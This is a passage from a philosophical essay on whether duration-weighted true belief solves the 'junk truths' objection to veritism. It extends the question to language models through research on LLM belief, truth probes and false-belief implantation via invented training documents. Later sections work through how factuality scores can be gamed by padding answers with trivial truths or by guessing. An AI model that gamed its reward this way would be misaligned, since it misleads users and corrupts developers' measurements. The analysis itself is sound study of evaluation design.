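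This gives some support to the idea that lasting junk is harmful, but it doesn't fit the formula easily. Suppose a woman remembers for ten years a phone number that she no longer uses. If she believes that it *was* her number, her belief is true and counts for 5.26 million belief-minutes, but she takes slightly longer to recall her current number. Under the formula with equal weights, she is better off remembering the old number unless it causes her to lose other true beliefs or make mistakes. Michaelian would say that she is better off forgetting it, because she no longer needs it. His judgement depends on some truths mattering more to her than others.

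His work also makes it harder to say when a belief ends. If a belief lasts as long as its record in memory, then nearly everything that reaches long-term memory lasts for life, and forgetting makes little difference to the total. If it lasts only while the person can recall it, it may come and go with the cues around them. Kawall describes someone who says that a friend lives at 621 Maple Street, but who picks out the correct address, 612, from a list. He asks whether this person knows the address, and leaves the question open. A supporter of retention weighting has to decide when a belief ends before she can fill in *d*. It seems most sensible to count only the time during which a person could recall the truth in ordinary circumstances, which fits Kawall's view that access matters as well as endurance.

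### Lifelong trivia and truths needed for seconds

Kawall and Michaelian published their cases before Masny's paper appeared, so neither was criticising his proposal. Most of the cases below test the reconstructed formula and do not come from published objections to Masny.

A woman can still recite the number plate of a neighbour's car sixty years after she learned it as a child, though she has never had any use for it. At school she learned how vaccines work, but she forgot after ten years. If each year of remembering either truth counts equally, the number plate is worth six times as much as the truth about vaccines.

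Significance weighting would correct this. If the number plate has a weight of 0.001, remembering it for sixty years is worth about as much as believing the truth about vaccines for three weeks. But then importance explains why the number plate is worth so little, and a veritist has to say where the weights come from, which retention weighting seemed to let her avoid. If her main concern is what people ought to believe, she can also reply that the child had no special reason to learn this number plate, because nobody could have predicted that it would stay in memory when thousands of similar details would not. That reply works for duties, but it doesn't change the value of the belief, and the woman looking back would still have to regard the number plate as one of her great successes as a thinker.

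Some truths seem valuable even though people need them only briefly. A man in a corridor full of smoke learns that the exit is on his left, uses this for thirty seconds and then forgets it. He gets half a belief-minute, a quarter of what Tom gets from the lake. A good defence of the formula is that the man's belief is valuable because it saves his life, which is practical rather than epistemic value. The belief also has great instrumental epistemic value, because surviving lets him believe other truths for decades. Similarly, an intermediate result that a mathematician needs for only a few seconds has instrumental epistemic value when it leads her to a theorem she will remember.

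This defence is less successful if nothing comes afterwards. Suppose a woman has wondered all her life what happened to her brother, who disappeared in a war. She finds out an hour before she dies. The truth gives her 60 belief-minutes, the same as thirty pieces of junk that last two minutes each. A defender could raise her total with a large weight, since Masny says only that value depends *in part* on duration. The defender can also plausibly say that it would have been better for her to find out years earlier. But if she had found out just one year earlier, the formula would make the truth worth nearly 9,000 times as much. Anyone who thinks it mattered most that she found out at all will want duration to count for much less than that.

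The value of each extra minute of belief could shrink over time, so that the first hour counts for much more than an hour ten years later. That would narrow the gap between the woman's last hour and a whole year, but also the gap between junk that people forget and truths that they keep. Retention weighting relies on the second gap to answer the junk problem.

### A memory that keeps almost everything

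Giving more weight to lasting beliefs would not reduce the junk problem for someone who never forgot anything. She would remember every fact she learned about lakes for the rest of her life, and she would lose nothing by learning another.

Michaelian discusses a woman whose memory comes closer to this than most people's. Researchers called her AJ, and she later identified herself as Jill Price. Given a date from much of her life, she can describe in detail what happened to her that day. She can recall the date of almost every Easter and what she did on it. Her memory is exceptional only for her own past, and it gave her no apparent advantage in her studies or daily life. She spends much of her time going over the past, because one memory keeps setting off others.

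Michaelian concludes that such a memory is no improvement on a normal one. He mentions the time it takes up, but he thinks the conclusion would hold even if AJ could stop dwelling on the past, because most of what she recalls would be trivial to an ordinary person. The formula gives weak support to the point about time and none to the point about triviality. If AJ remembers ten more truths about each day than other people do, she has about 110,000 extra beliefs after thirty years. For her memory to lower her total, the hours she spends reminiscing would have to keep her from learning a similar number of equally lasting truths.

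A supporter of retention weighting can reply that the proposal was meant only for ordinary human minds. What people ought to do depends on what they can do, so a being with a different memory may have different duties. Michaelian restricts his own thesis in the same way, and allows that a creature with unlimited computing power would have no need to forget. Perhaps someone with a perfect memory should learn every fact she comes across. But Gélineau imagined a similar case, an immortal with unlimited mental capacity, and saw little to envy in a life spent learning the entries in an old phone book. If he is right, forgetting can't be the only reason that ordinary people are allowed to ignore the phone book.

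### A notebook that never forgets

People can also keep facts outside their heads. In their 1998 paper "The Extended Mind", which Masny cites, Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address there as readily as other people would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

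If they are right, notebooks offer an easy way to raise one's total. Suppose a healthy woman copies 10,000 trivial truths into a notebook and carries it for forty years. If each entry is a belief, she gains 400,000 years' worth of true belief from a few weeks' work. Without the notebook, she would have forgotten nearly all of these facts within days, so the limits of human memory no longer rule out a duty to collect junk.

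A defender can deny that the entries are beliefs. On that view, the woman believes that the notebook contains many facts about lakes, but she doesn't believe the facts until she looks them up. This is a common response to Clark and Chalmers, and it restores the limit. But the solution to the junk problem then depends on a disputed claim about where the mind ends.

A defender who accepts their view about Otto can reply that they don't count everything a person has written down as a belief. Otto relies on his notebook constantly, trusts it without checking, and can easily find what he needs. A woman who never opens her book of lakes doesn't rely on it, and the more she copies into it, the longer it would take her to find anything. Michaelian's point about retrieval therefore applies to written records too. But this reply would be weaker if the book had a good index or if she consulted it every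 day.

### Practising junk until it sticks

The limits of memory aren't entirely fixed, since people can remember almost anything if they practise enough. Suppose a man reviews phone book entries with flashcards, and five minutes of review, spread over many years, is enough to keep one entry for fifty years. Keeping 4,380 entries would then take 365 hours. If a fact of chemistry takes twenty minutes because he must first understand it, the same 365 hours would be enough for only 1,095 facts. If every belief has equal weight, he would get four times as much credit for learning the phone book as for learning chemistry.

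This is a more serious problem for retention weighting than a number plate that happens to stick in someone's memory, because the man is following the formula. His case doesn't depend on luck, an unusual brain or a disputed theory of the mind. Following the formula means choosing whatever truths he can keep with the least effort, and those may well be short, isolated and dull.

The best reply is that the assumed times are wrong. If the Bjorks are right about scaffolding, new facts are easier to retain when a person can connect them to what she already knows. Facts of chemistry are connected, so the thousandth may take much less effort than the first, while the thousandth phone number is at least as hard as the first. A chemist also uses what she knows, which saves her much of the reviewing. If so, a person who follows the formula and tries to hold as many truths as possible for as long as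 possible should study connected subjects, which is roughly what a sensible teacher would advise.

How well this reply works depends partly on psychology. Even if learning chemistry scores higher than memorizing the phone book, it does so only because chemistry is easier to retain. If someone invented a pill that fixed phone numbers permanently in the mind, memorizing the phone book would again score higher under the formula. A veritist who finds that unacceptable needs to give important truths more weight, whether or not she also gives more weight to beliefs that last.

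### False beliefs that last

Errors can last as long as truths. If time makes a true belief more valuable, it should presumably make a false one worse. Someone who is wrong about her blood group for sixty years seems worse off than someone who is wrong about it for an afternoon. A fixed penalty for each error would not reflect how long the error lasted, and it would be tiny compared with the millions of belief-minutes that a lasting truth can add to a score.

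But a penalty that grows with time has a strange effect on what a person should believe. Let *t* be the time for which she would keep a belief if it were true, and *f* the time for which she would keep it if it were false. Her expected score for believing is

*pRt* − (1 − *p*)*Wf*.

If *t* and *f* are equal, time makes no difference to how confident she needs to be. With *R* at 1 and *W* at 4, she should believe something if she is more than 80% sure of it. But people often correct errors, so *f* may be much shorter than *t*. Suppose a woman in a new job is 30% sure that a colleague's name is Marian. She will remember the name for ten years if she is right, but someone will correct her after a year if she is wrong. Her expected score, measured in years, is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 4 × 1 = 0.2, which is above zero. She should apparently believe that the name is Marian, even though she thinks this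 is probably false.

The calculation goes wrong because it compares believing with never finding out. If she withheld judgement, she would presumably still learn her colleague's name within the year. Believing it now would then gain her only one extra year of true belief if she is right. Her expected score is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 4 × 1 = −2.5, so she should wait. This reply covers most ordinary cases. It fails if she would learn the name only because someone heard her get it wrong, though she could usually just ask. A separate rule against believing what the evidence doesn't support would cover the remaining cases.

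Many lasting beliefs are partly true and partly false. On Perrine's account, a complex belief gets its value from its parts. If we add time to this account, a largely accurate picture of a town gains value for every year that a person keeps it. Without something like his account, a single wrong detail would make the whole picture count as an error, and its negative value would grow every day the person kept it.

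Memory also creates false beliefs, as when someone clearly remembers a conversation that never took place. Katherine Puddifoot and Lisa Bortolotti, in *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* (2018), argue that the mechanisms behind some of these errors also make people more likely to gain true beliefs and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* likewise finds little evidence that generating new content generally makes memory less accurate. A veritist can therefore accept some lasting errors if they come with a memory that does well overall. Forgetting may also help. Michaelian notes that memory can't directly detect which of its records are inaccurate, but that it could still lose access to inaccurate records at a higher rate than accurate ones. If it does, a person's false beliefs will on average not last as long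 as her true ones, and her memory will look better when we add up belief-minutes than when we count the errors it produces.

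## What a reward counts when a language model answers

The junk objection is about what people ought to believe, but it also applies to language models, because their answers can be full of pointless truths whether or not the models believe them. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model believes any of what it writes.

### Can a word predictor have beliefs?

Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compares a man named Bob with BOT, an imaginary question-answering program built on a language model. Alice asks both which country is south of Rwanda, and both answer Burundi. Bob understands that a person is asking, has some idea of what she wants to know, and means to inform her. If he had doubts, he could look at a map or ask a friend. The model inside BOT only computes which words are likely to come next. It does the same with "After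 the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", where the likely continuation is "the Shire", although Burundi is a real place and the Shire is not. Shanahan grants that a model contains knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but Alice would be using a figure of speech if she said that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was.

In a short clarification, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says his claim is about when the word "belief" is apt, and denies that he meant, as some readers thought, that a system built on word prediction could never have beliefs. The word fits most naturally when someone finds something out and then acts differently, as when a person walks over to a pot to see whether it is full of water. A program that only exchanges text with a user can't do that. Shanahan thinks we need less caution about the word as developers add images, web searches,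 the ability to run code, and finally a body. Many chatbots now have the first three, so by his standard the case against speaking of their beliefs is weaker than it was in 2022.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, object to any argument that a system has no beliefs because it was trained to predict words. Training sets a goal, and a system might reach that goal by keeping track of what is true. Some record of where countries are, for example, helps a system predict how a sentence about central Africa continues. Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), adds a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favours reproduction, not truth, yet it produced animals that are right about many things. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the argument that a model trained only to predict the next word can't represent the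 world.

Suppose they are right and a model represents the world. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are language models rational?*, argue that this isn't enough for belief. Someone who imagines that he is the head chef at a French restaurant represents himself as a chef, but his imagining isn't defective just because he isn't one. If he *believed* it, his belief would be defective simply because it was false. The standard of correctness for beliefs is truth. For the internal states of a model trained only on text, the standard is how well they help to predict the text. A simple but false picture of the world would meet that standard better than a true one if it predicted the text better.

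On this view, if human raters reward truthful answers, training selects a model's internal states partly for their contribution to truthfulness, and those states may become beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues admit that the link to truth is imperfect, because raters can only reward what they take to be true. They also conclude that a model trained for truthfulness should be consistent, because two contradictory beliefs can't both be true. A model meant only to imitate text from the internet need not be, because that text contradicts itself.

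On this account, selection for predicting text prevents a state from being a belief. But evolution's selection for reproduction might seem to prevent it too, and then people would have no beliefs. A defender could reply that evolution gave eyesight the more specific function of showing what is there, and that training on text alone gives a model nothing similar. It isn't obvious who is right. Still, if Hofweber and colleagues are correct, the reward that encourages a model to pad its answers could also give it beliefs.

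They propose a measure of a model's credence as well. Ask the model "Is it the case that *p*?", add up the probabilities it gives to every way of saying yes, and divide by the total for every way of saying yes or no:

credence in *p* = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)].

If forms of "yes" have a total probability of 0.72, forms of "no" have 0.08, and evasive replies have 0.2, the model's credence is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.08) = 0.9. This measure covers every proposition someone can ask about, including those about commas and motes of dust, but it would not work for a model that had learned to lie.

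### Looking inside the model

A model's answer might not match what it represents internally, so some researchers try to bypass its answers. They feed the model true and false statements, record the numbers it computes internally for each one, and train a small separate program, called a probe, to tell from those numbers alone whether the statement was true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported good results with this method. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it using LLaMA 30b, a model from Meta. Probes they trained on other subjects, such as animals and cities, correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about science.

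They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%. The probes had evidently picked up something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but not in the negated ones.

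A different method, from Collin Burns and colleagues, uses no labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, and penalises it for giving 0.5 to both. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried it, most of the probes met these requirements by detecting which sentence contained a negation, and their accuracy was between 50% and 57%. Better training data might fix that fault, but a probe could still meet the requirements perfectly without having found truth, because the probability that a statement is true *and commonly believed* and the probability that it is false *or not commonly believed* also add up to 1.

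These experiments don't show that the model had no beliefs, only that two ways of looking for them failed. Herrmann and Levinstein later set out four conditions that an internal representation should meet, at least to some degree, before we call it a belief:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it respects logic, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
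- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model relies on it when producing text.

For the last condition, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella in the rain. A researcher alters its internal numbers so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead. That would be some evidence that the representation was guiding the answer. They leave open whether any model meets all four conditions. None of the conditions concerns importance, so a representation of the 323rd entry in a phone book could meet them just as well as one of how stars form.

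### Evidence from what models do

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to give models false beliefs and tested how deep those beliefs went. One false claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers tested whether the model used the claim in related work, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget; whether it kept to the claim when challenged, for example in a four-turn debate with another model; and whether its internal representations of the claim resembled those of real knowledge.

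Instructing a model to accept the claim changed how it did related tasks, but the model often gave the claim up when challenged. Editing particular components of the model worked badly throughout. Models trained on 40,000 invented documents consistent with the claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages, often passed all three kinds of test. The failures mostly involved claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It is hard to say whether that model believed the law, and Slocum and colleagues treat depth of belief as a matter of degree.

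Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its actions well enough. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test models by this standard, using behaviour alone. They gave the models 500 cases in each of three settings: whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which way a social science experiment turned out. For each case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They then estimated one number per case from some of the outputs, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the other outputs.

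For highly capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models were much less predictable. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one didn't detectably improve the predictions. This is good evidence that it is useful to speak of beliefs in capable models, at least for questions with two possible answers. It wouldn't answer Shanahan's question, because he already accepts such talk as a convenient shorthand and asks whether the word "belief" applies in its full sense.

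People who accept that a language model's answers involve beliefs can still disagree about what has those beliefs. It could be the trained model, which thousands of people may be using at once, or the model as it runs in one conversation. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an account on which the beliefs belong to the "Assistant", a character that later training selects from the many a model learns to portray. Shanahan and colleagues have suggested treating a chatbot's dialogue as role play, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends this as a way to describe humanlike language without assuming a humanlike inner life. An actor playing a doctor says many things about medicine without thereby believing them. Smolin and Wilder found that the beliefs they inferred changed considerably as a model reasoned through a problem, which is a reason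 to distinguish the model in a single conversation from the trained model.

### Padding without a believer

Padding an answer requires three things:

1. Someone can count the true items in it.
2. Whatever produces the answer also settles how many items it contains.
3. The score rises with the number of true items.

None of these involves belief. Suppose a user asks which lake is the largest entirely in Canada, and the score is one point for each true statement. A programmer writes a short script that prints "Great Bear Lake is the largest" and then prints that each of 10,000 other Canadian lakes in a table is smaller. The script scores 10,001. Nobody thinks the script believes anything, and its score is the same whether or not language models have beliefs.

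The word "settles" doesn't imply a decision either. A language model meets the second condition if its answers can vary in length and training can change that length. This kind of padding stops if any of the three conditions is removed. If the user asks for exactly three lakes and the checker ignores any others, extra lakes don't raise the reward. If the reward depends only on whether a final number matches the known solution, there are no items to add.

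People can pad in the same way without gaining any beliefs. A student whose examiner gives a mark for every correct fact may write down everything she remembers about the French Revolution, including facts irrelevant to the question. She believed all of it before the exam. The marking scheme encourages her only to write truths down, whereas a veritist might tell her to believe as many as possible.

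What a model has stored can also differ from what it mentions in its answers. Slocum and colleagues mixed ordinary web pages into the training data and put a special tag at the start of each invented document. Without these steps, the model brought up the implanted fact too often in reply to unrelated questions. If a model mentions cake temperatures when someone asks about tax, the fault is in its answer, regardless of what it believes about cakes.

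So a script can pad an answer without believing anything, but the philosophical objection still requires a believer, because it targets veritism, a theory about what is good for a mind. The script's 10,000 sentences about smaller lakes show that the score is a poor measure of helpfulness, but they don't refute veritism.

The user, however, can form beliefs from the answer. If she reads the script's output and accepts it, she has 10,001 true beliefs about lakes. A veritist who values every true belief equally, and ignores the time it took to read them, has to say that the long answer did her far more epistemic good than the short one. This is the junk objection again, with the user in place of the woman with the atlas. It applies whether the answer came from a script, a language model or a friend.

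### When an assertion is pointless

Unlike a belief held in memory, an assertion takes up another person's time, and it usually comes in response to something. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice describes what people expect of one another when they talk. Under his maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more. He compares talking to helping someone mend a car. If she needs four screws, she expects you to hand her four, not two or six.

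Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood pressure tablets. The year in which chemists first made ibuprofen would be padding. A warning that the combination can harm the kidneys would be relevant, even though he didn't ask about his kidneys, because he wants to know whether the combination is safe for him. A good answer may therefore need to go beyond the literal question. He would need the year if he were writing a history of painkillers.

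Grice had doubts about the second part of the maxim. Giving too much information might only waste time, and a separate maxim, to be relevant, might already rule it out. He answered the first doubt by noting that extra details can also confuse people by raising side issues, and mislead them, because they assume that the speaker had some reason for including each one. If the chatbot mentions that ibuprofen tablets are often pink, the man may wonder whether he should avoid the white ones.

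Long "or" statements break the maxim in the opposite direction, by saying too little. Someone who believes that copper conducts electricity loses nothing by also believing "copper conducts electricity or the library opens at nine." But if she says this to a friend, he will infer that she doesn't know which half is true, so a true sentence will have given him a false belief about her. A score that only checked whether each sentence was true would not detect that harm.

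Grice was writing about speakers who mean to communicate, and Shanahan denies that a simple program like BOT has any such intention. The maxim is still a useful standard for the text, because the man with the tablets will read significance into an odd detail whether or not a speaker put it there for a reason. We can ask what a cooperative pharmacist would have told him. Pointlessness is easier to judge in an answer than in a mind, because we usually have a fair idea of what someone asking a question wants to know.

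A request gives only a fair idea of what the user wants to know, though. "Tell me about Great Bear Lake" leaves open whether the lake's depth matters, and a child and a hydrologist would need different answers. A reward based on Grice would require estimating the user's purpose, which is much harder than checking whether a sentence about the lake is true.

### How long facts last in a model's weights

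There appears to be no published proposal to apply retention weighting to a language model's reward, so the versions considered here are an attempt to work out what such a reward could measure. They differ in whether retention is measured in the model's parameters, the text it is working from, or the person who reads the answer.

The parameters, which engineers also call weights, are where a model stores what it learned in training. They usually stay fixed while people use the model. Herrmann and Levinstein note that a standard model carries nothing over in its weights from one conversation to the next. Every fact stored there therefore lasts as long as that version of the model does. If *d* is the same for every fact, the formula for retention weighting becomes

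*V* = *d*(*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>),

which is the old sum multiplied by a constant. If a company uses a model for two years, the boiling point of water and the middle name of a forgotten footballer both last two years. With equal weights, whichever model stores more facts scores higher, just as it would on a simple count.

This comparison comes out the same whether the beliefs belong to the model or to each conversation. If there are a million conversations of ten minutes each, counting by conversation gives every stored fact ten million belief-minutes, so the footballer's middle name gets as many as the boiling point of water. Retaining a belief can even be a fault. A model may store the name of a country's prime minister correctly and keep producing it for a year after she loses an election. The belief is no longer true, so a sensible formula would have to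 stop counting it on the day she left office.

A language model can lose facts when developers train it further. They could ask it 10,000 questions before and after the training and give credit for the answers it still gives. Developers have reason to care about this kind of retention, but measuring it would separate junk from what matters only if further training tended to remove junk. It may not, because models generally do better on facts that appear often in their training text, and people write more about film stars' marriages than about rare drug interactions. Herrmann and Levinstein also hesitate to require that beliefs stay stable while training is changing the weights, since nobody has worked out how much stability would be desirable.

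Slocum and colleagues measured depth, meaning how widely a model applies a claim and whether it defends the claim under pressure. Depth differs from retention because it doesn't depend on how long the model holds the claim. How widely the model uses a fact is a more promising measure than duration, because it separates a fact that affects many other answers, such as how gravity weakens with distance, from a number plate that affects none. Scoring facts this way would be closer to weighting them by explanatory power, but it would share the problems of that approach, and the result would depend on which tasks the tester included.

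### Working text and saved notes

During a conversation, a language model works from a stretch of text called its context, which includes the user's questions and the model's earlier answers. A score could give each true statement one point for every later exchange in which it remains in the context. In a conversation of ten exchanges that all fit in the context, twenty pointless truths in the first answer would each remain for nine more exchanges, earning 20 × 9 = 180 points in total. The diagnosis the user was hoping for would earn nothing if it came in the last answer. Such a score would reward padding, especially early in the conversation.

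Text also stays in the context after the model has stopped relying on it. When Slocum and colleagues put a false claim into a model's instructions, the model often abandoned the claim during the debate, even though it was still in the instructions. Smolin and Wilder also found that a model's inferred beliefs shift as it reasons. So how long a sentence remains in the context is a poor guide to how long the model believes it, if it believes it at all.

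Some chatbots save notes about a user and put them back into the context in later conversations. These notes resemble Otto's notebook. They last until someone deletes them, so forgetting doesn't clear out junk as it does in human memory. If the model selects what to save, a reward for lasting notes would teach it to save everything and delete nothing, which could raise its score without improving its answers.

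A developer could instead count how often a saved note improves a later answer. A note that the user is allergic to nuts would help whenever she asks for a recipe, while a note that her mug is blue would probably never help. The count would distinguish these notes, but it would measure use rather than retention, and a note can be kept for years without being used. The developer would also need to consider how much each use mattered, because a note about how she likes her emails to begin might help every day, and a note about her reaction to penicillin only once.

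### What readers remember

The remaining option is to reward an answer for what its reader still believes later. This is closest to Masny's proposal, because the reader's memory has the usual human limits. A researcher could give people answers to read, wait a week, and test them on the content.

The result would depend heavily on whether she counted the facts readers remembered or measured the share of the answer's facts that they remembered. Suppose a short answer makes two useful statements and readers have a 50% chance of remembering each, so they remember one on average. A longer version adds eighteen asides, each with a 10% chance of being remembered, and the clutter reduces the chance for each useful statement to 30%. Its readers remember 18 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.4 facts on average. The padded answer scores higher by number, although its readers are less likely to remember what they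 needed. It scores lower by share, at 12% compared with 50% for the short answer.

The share looks better here because it reflects how padding harms readers by crowding out other content. But it would favour an answer that made one striking remark and stopped. People tend to remember what is funny or surprising. A man who asks about ibuprofen might remember an anecdote about its inventor's hangover after he has forgotten the maximum dose, so a model rewarded for memorable truths could learn to tell anecdotes.

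Many good answers also don't need to be remembered for long. A traveller who asks which platform her train leaves from needs the answer for only five minutes, and someone who can ask the chatbot again tomorrow may have little reason to memorise the answer today. A medical student does need to remember what she is taught, so a reward based on delayed tests might suit a program designed for teaching. But the examiner would still have to choose questions about the material the student was supposed to learn, because a test that included the anecdotes would give credit for those too.

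Waiting a week to score each answer would also be slow and expensive, because training by reward uses scores for many thousands of answers. A developer could instead train a second model to predict what readers will remember and use its predictions as the reward. But the first model would then learn to produce text that the second model rates as memorable, which readers might not actually remember.

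## How scores for factual answers respond to trivial claims

Padding doesn't raise a model's score on a test that marks each answer right or wrong. If a model gets 1 point for naming Great Bear Lake as the largest lake entirely in Canada, it gets no more for adding the lake's depth and a list of its fish.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe a different fault in tests like this: they encourage guessing. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both earn 0 points, any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. A blind guess at a birthday, for example, is right about once in 365 times, so it earns about 0.003 points on average. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Of ten well-known tests that Kalai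 and colleagues examined, nine marked answers strictly right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know".

They suggest telling the model in advance how confident it should be to answer. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 from answering, so it does better to say that it doesn't know. The score for beliefs with *R* and *W* uses the same arithmetic, but here the examiner picks the questions, so the model can't raise its score by adding safe ones.

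Many requests, such as "Write a biography of Michael Collins", have no single right answer. Kalai and colleagues note that one could count a long answer as wrong if it contains any falsehood. Padding would then never help, since every extra claim might be false. If each claim has an independent 99% chance of being true, an answer with ten claims has about a 90% chance of containing no errors, and one with thirty claims about 74%. But this rule discourages useful detail just as much as padding, and a biography with one wrong date would score no better than one that was entirely made up. Kalai and colleagues grant that it would be natural to consider how many errors an answer contains.

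### Splitting an answer into claims

*FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that splits an answer into atomic claims, which are short statements of one fact each, and checks each claim separately. Whole sentences are too coarse to check because they often contain several facts. In the answers studied, ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

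Researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. A language model split each biography into separate claims, and human workers corrected the splits. Other workers then marked each claim as irrelevant to the request, supported by the English Wikipedia, or not supported. For example, "Great Bear Lake is the largest lake entirely in Canada and drains into the Pacific" contains two claims. Wikipedia supports the first but not the second, since the lake drains towards the Arctic.

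Factual precision is the share of an answer's atomic claims that the checker finds supported, so the sentence about the lake has a precision of 1/2. A system's FActScore is its average precision over the requests it answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. Min and colleagues also built a program that splits and checks answers, and its estimates came within 2% of the human scores.

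FActScore explicitly gives every atomic fact equal weight, so "Michael Collins flew on Apollo 11" and "Michael Collins was a person" each count as one fact. The label for irrelevant claims gives some protection against padding. The published percentages add up only if irrelevant claims stay in the total without counting as supported, so a fact about lakes in an astronaut's biography would lower the score. But "Michael Collins was a person" is relevant and true, so it would count as supported.

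Min and colleagues found that claims towards the end of a biography were wrong considerably more often than those near the beginning, partly because people write less about the facts that come later. A model that extends its answer with real information will therefore tend to lower its precision, which adding obvious truths would not do.

### What one more true claim adds

Let *F* be the number of supported claims in an answer and *T* the number of all its claims. Adding one supported claim changes precision from *F*/*T* to (*F* + 1)/(*T* + 1), an increase of

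(*T* − *F*) / [*T*(*T* + 1)].

Padding an answer with trivial truths raises its precision only if the answer contains errors, because the added claims dilute them. Trivial beliefs raise the share of a person's beliefs that are true in the same way.

Like that share, precision gives a perfect score to a single true claim. A simple correction is to add 1 to the denominator, which gives the smoothed precision *F*/(*T* + 1). One true claim then scores only 0.5, while ten score 10/11, or about 0.91, so a model can't do well by saying one safe thing and stopping. However, an extra true claim now *always* raises the score, even if the answer had no errors. The gain is

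(*F* + 1)/(*T* + 2) − *F*/(*T* + 1) = [(*F* + 1)(*T* + 1) − *F*(*T* + 2)] / [(*T* + 1)(*T* + 2)] = (*T* + 1 − *F*) / [(*T* + 1)(*T* + 2)].

The denominator is positive, so the gain has the same sign as *T* + 1 − *F*. An answer can't have more supported claims than total claims, so *F* is at most *T*, and *T* + 1 − *F* is at least 1. The gain is therefore positive, whatever the added claim is about.

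An answer with 8 supported claims out of 10 has a smoothed precision of 8/11, or 0.727. Adding ten trivial truths raises it to 18/21, or 0.857, although the answer still contains the same two mistakes and the additions give the reader no useful information.

Padding also changes which uncertain claims raise the expected score. If a new claim has a probability *p* of being supported, the expected score after adding it is (*F* + *p*)/(*T* + 2), which is higher than the current score, *F*/(*T* + 1), only if *p* is greater than the current score. An informative claim that is 80% likely to be supported would raise the expected score before padding, because 0.8 is more than 0.727, but lower it after padding, because 0.8 is less than 0.857. Padding therefore creates an incentive to leave out a useful claim.

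### Credit for a fixed number of facts

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) presents a later version of the method for a wider range of requests. The program goes through an answer sentence by sentence and extracts only verifiable claims, which describe an event or a state of affairs that someone could look up. It skips advice, opinions and fiction. It then searches Google for each claim, and a language model judges whether the results support it. *VeriFastScore* (2025) presents a faster version that also works with verifiable claims.

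Song and colleagues compared their way of splitting text into claims with that of SAFE, an earlier system that had adapted FActScore's method. Three people made 360 judgements in total and preferred SAFE's lists only 26 times. They complained about trivial claims, such as "3.2 is a number", and about overlapping ones. For example, SAFE had split one true remark about Longwood House into four supported claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums, and that it is one of the best in the world.

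VeriScore's rule is less prone to this, but it can still admit trivial claims because it tests whether a claim can be checked, regardless of whether it is worth making. Song and colleagues give "Westborough is a town in Worcester, MA" as an example of a verifiable state. "Great Bear Lake is a lake in Canada" would also qualify.

VeriScore combines precision with recall, which measures how much of the expected information an answer provides. No one knows how many facts a good answer should contain, so Song and colleagues follow SAFE in using a fixed number, *K*. Recall is *F*/*K* until the answer has *K* supported claims, and 1 from then on. The final score is

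F1@*K* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low if either part is low. Below *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*F*/(*T* + *K*). Another true claim adds 1 to *F* and 1 to *T*, and since *F* is smaller than *T* + *K*, the score always rises. Once the answer has *K* supported claims, it simplifies to 2*F*/(*T* + *F*), and another true claim helps only by diluting errors. The table shows the effect when *K* is 20.

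| Answer | Precision | Smoothed precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 claims supported | 0.800 | 0.727 | 0.533 |
| The same answer plus 10 trivial truths | 0.900 | 0.857 | 0.900 |
| The same answer plus 22 trivial truths | 0.938 | 0.909 | 0.968 |
| Two useful truths and nothing else | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.182 |
| Twenty trivial truths and nothing else | 1.000 | 0.952 | 1.000 |

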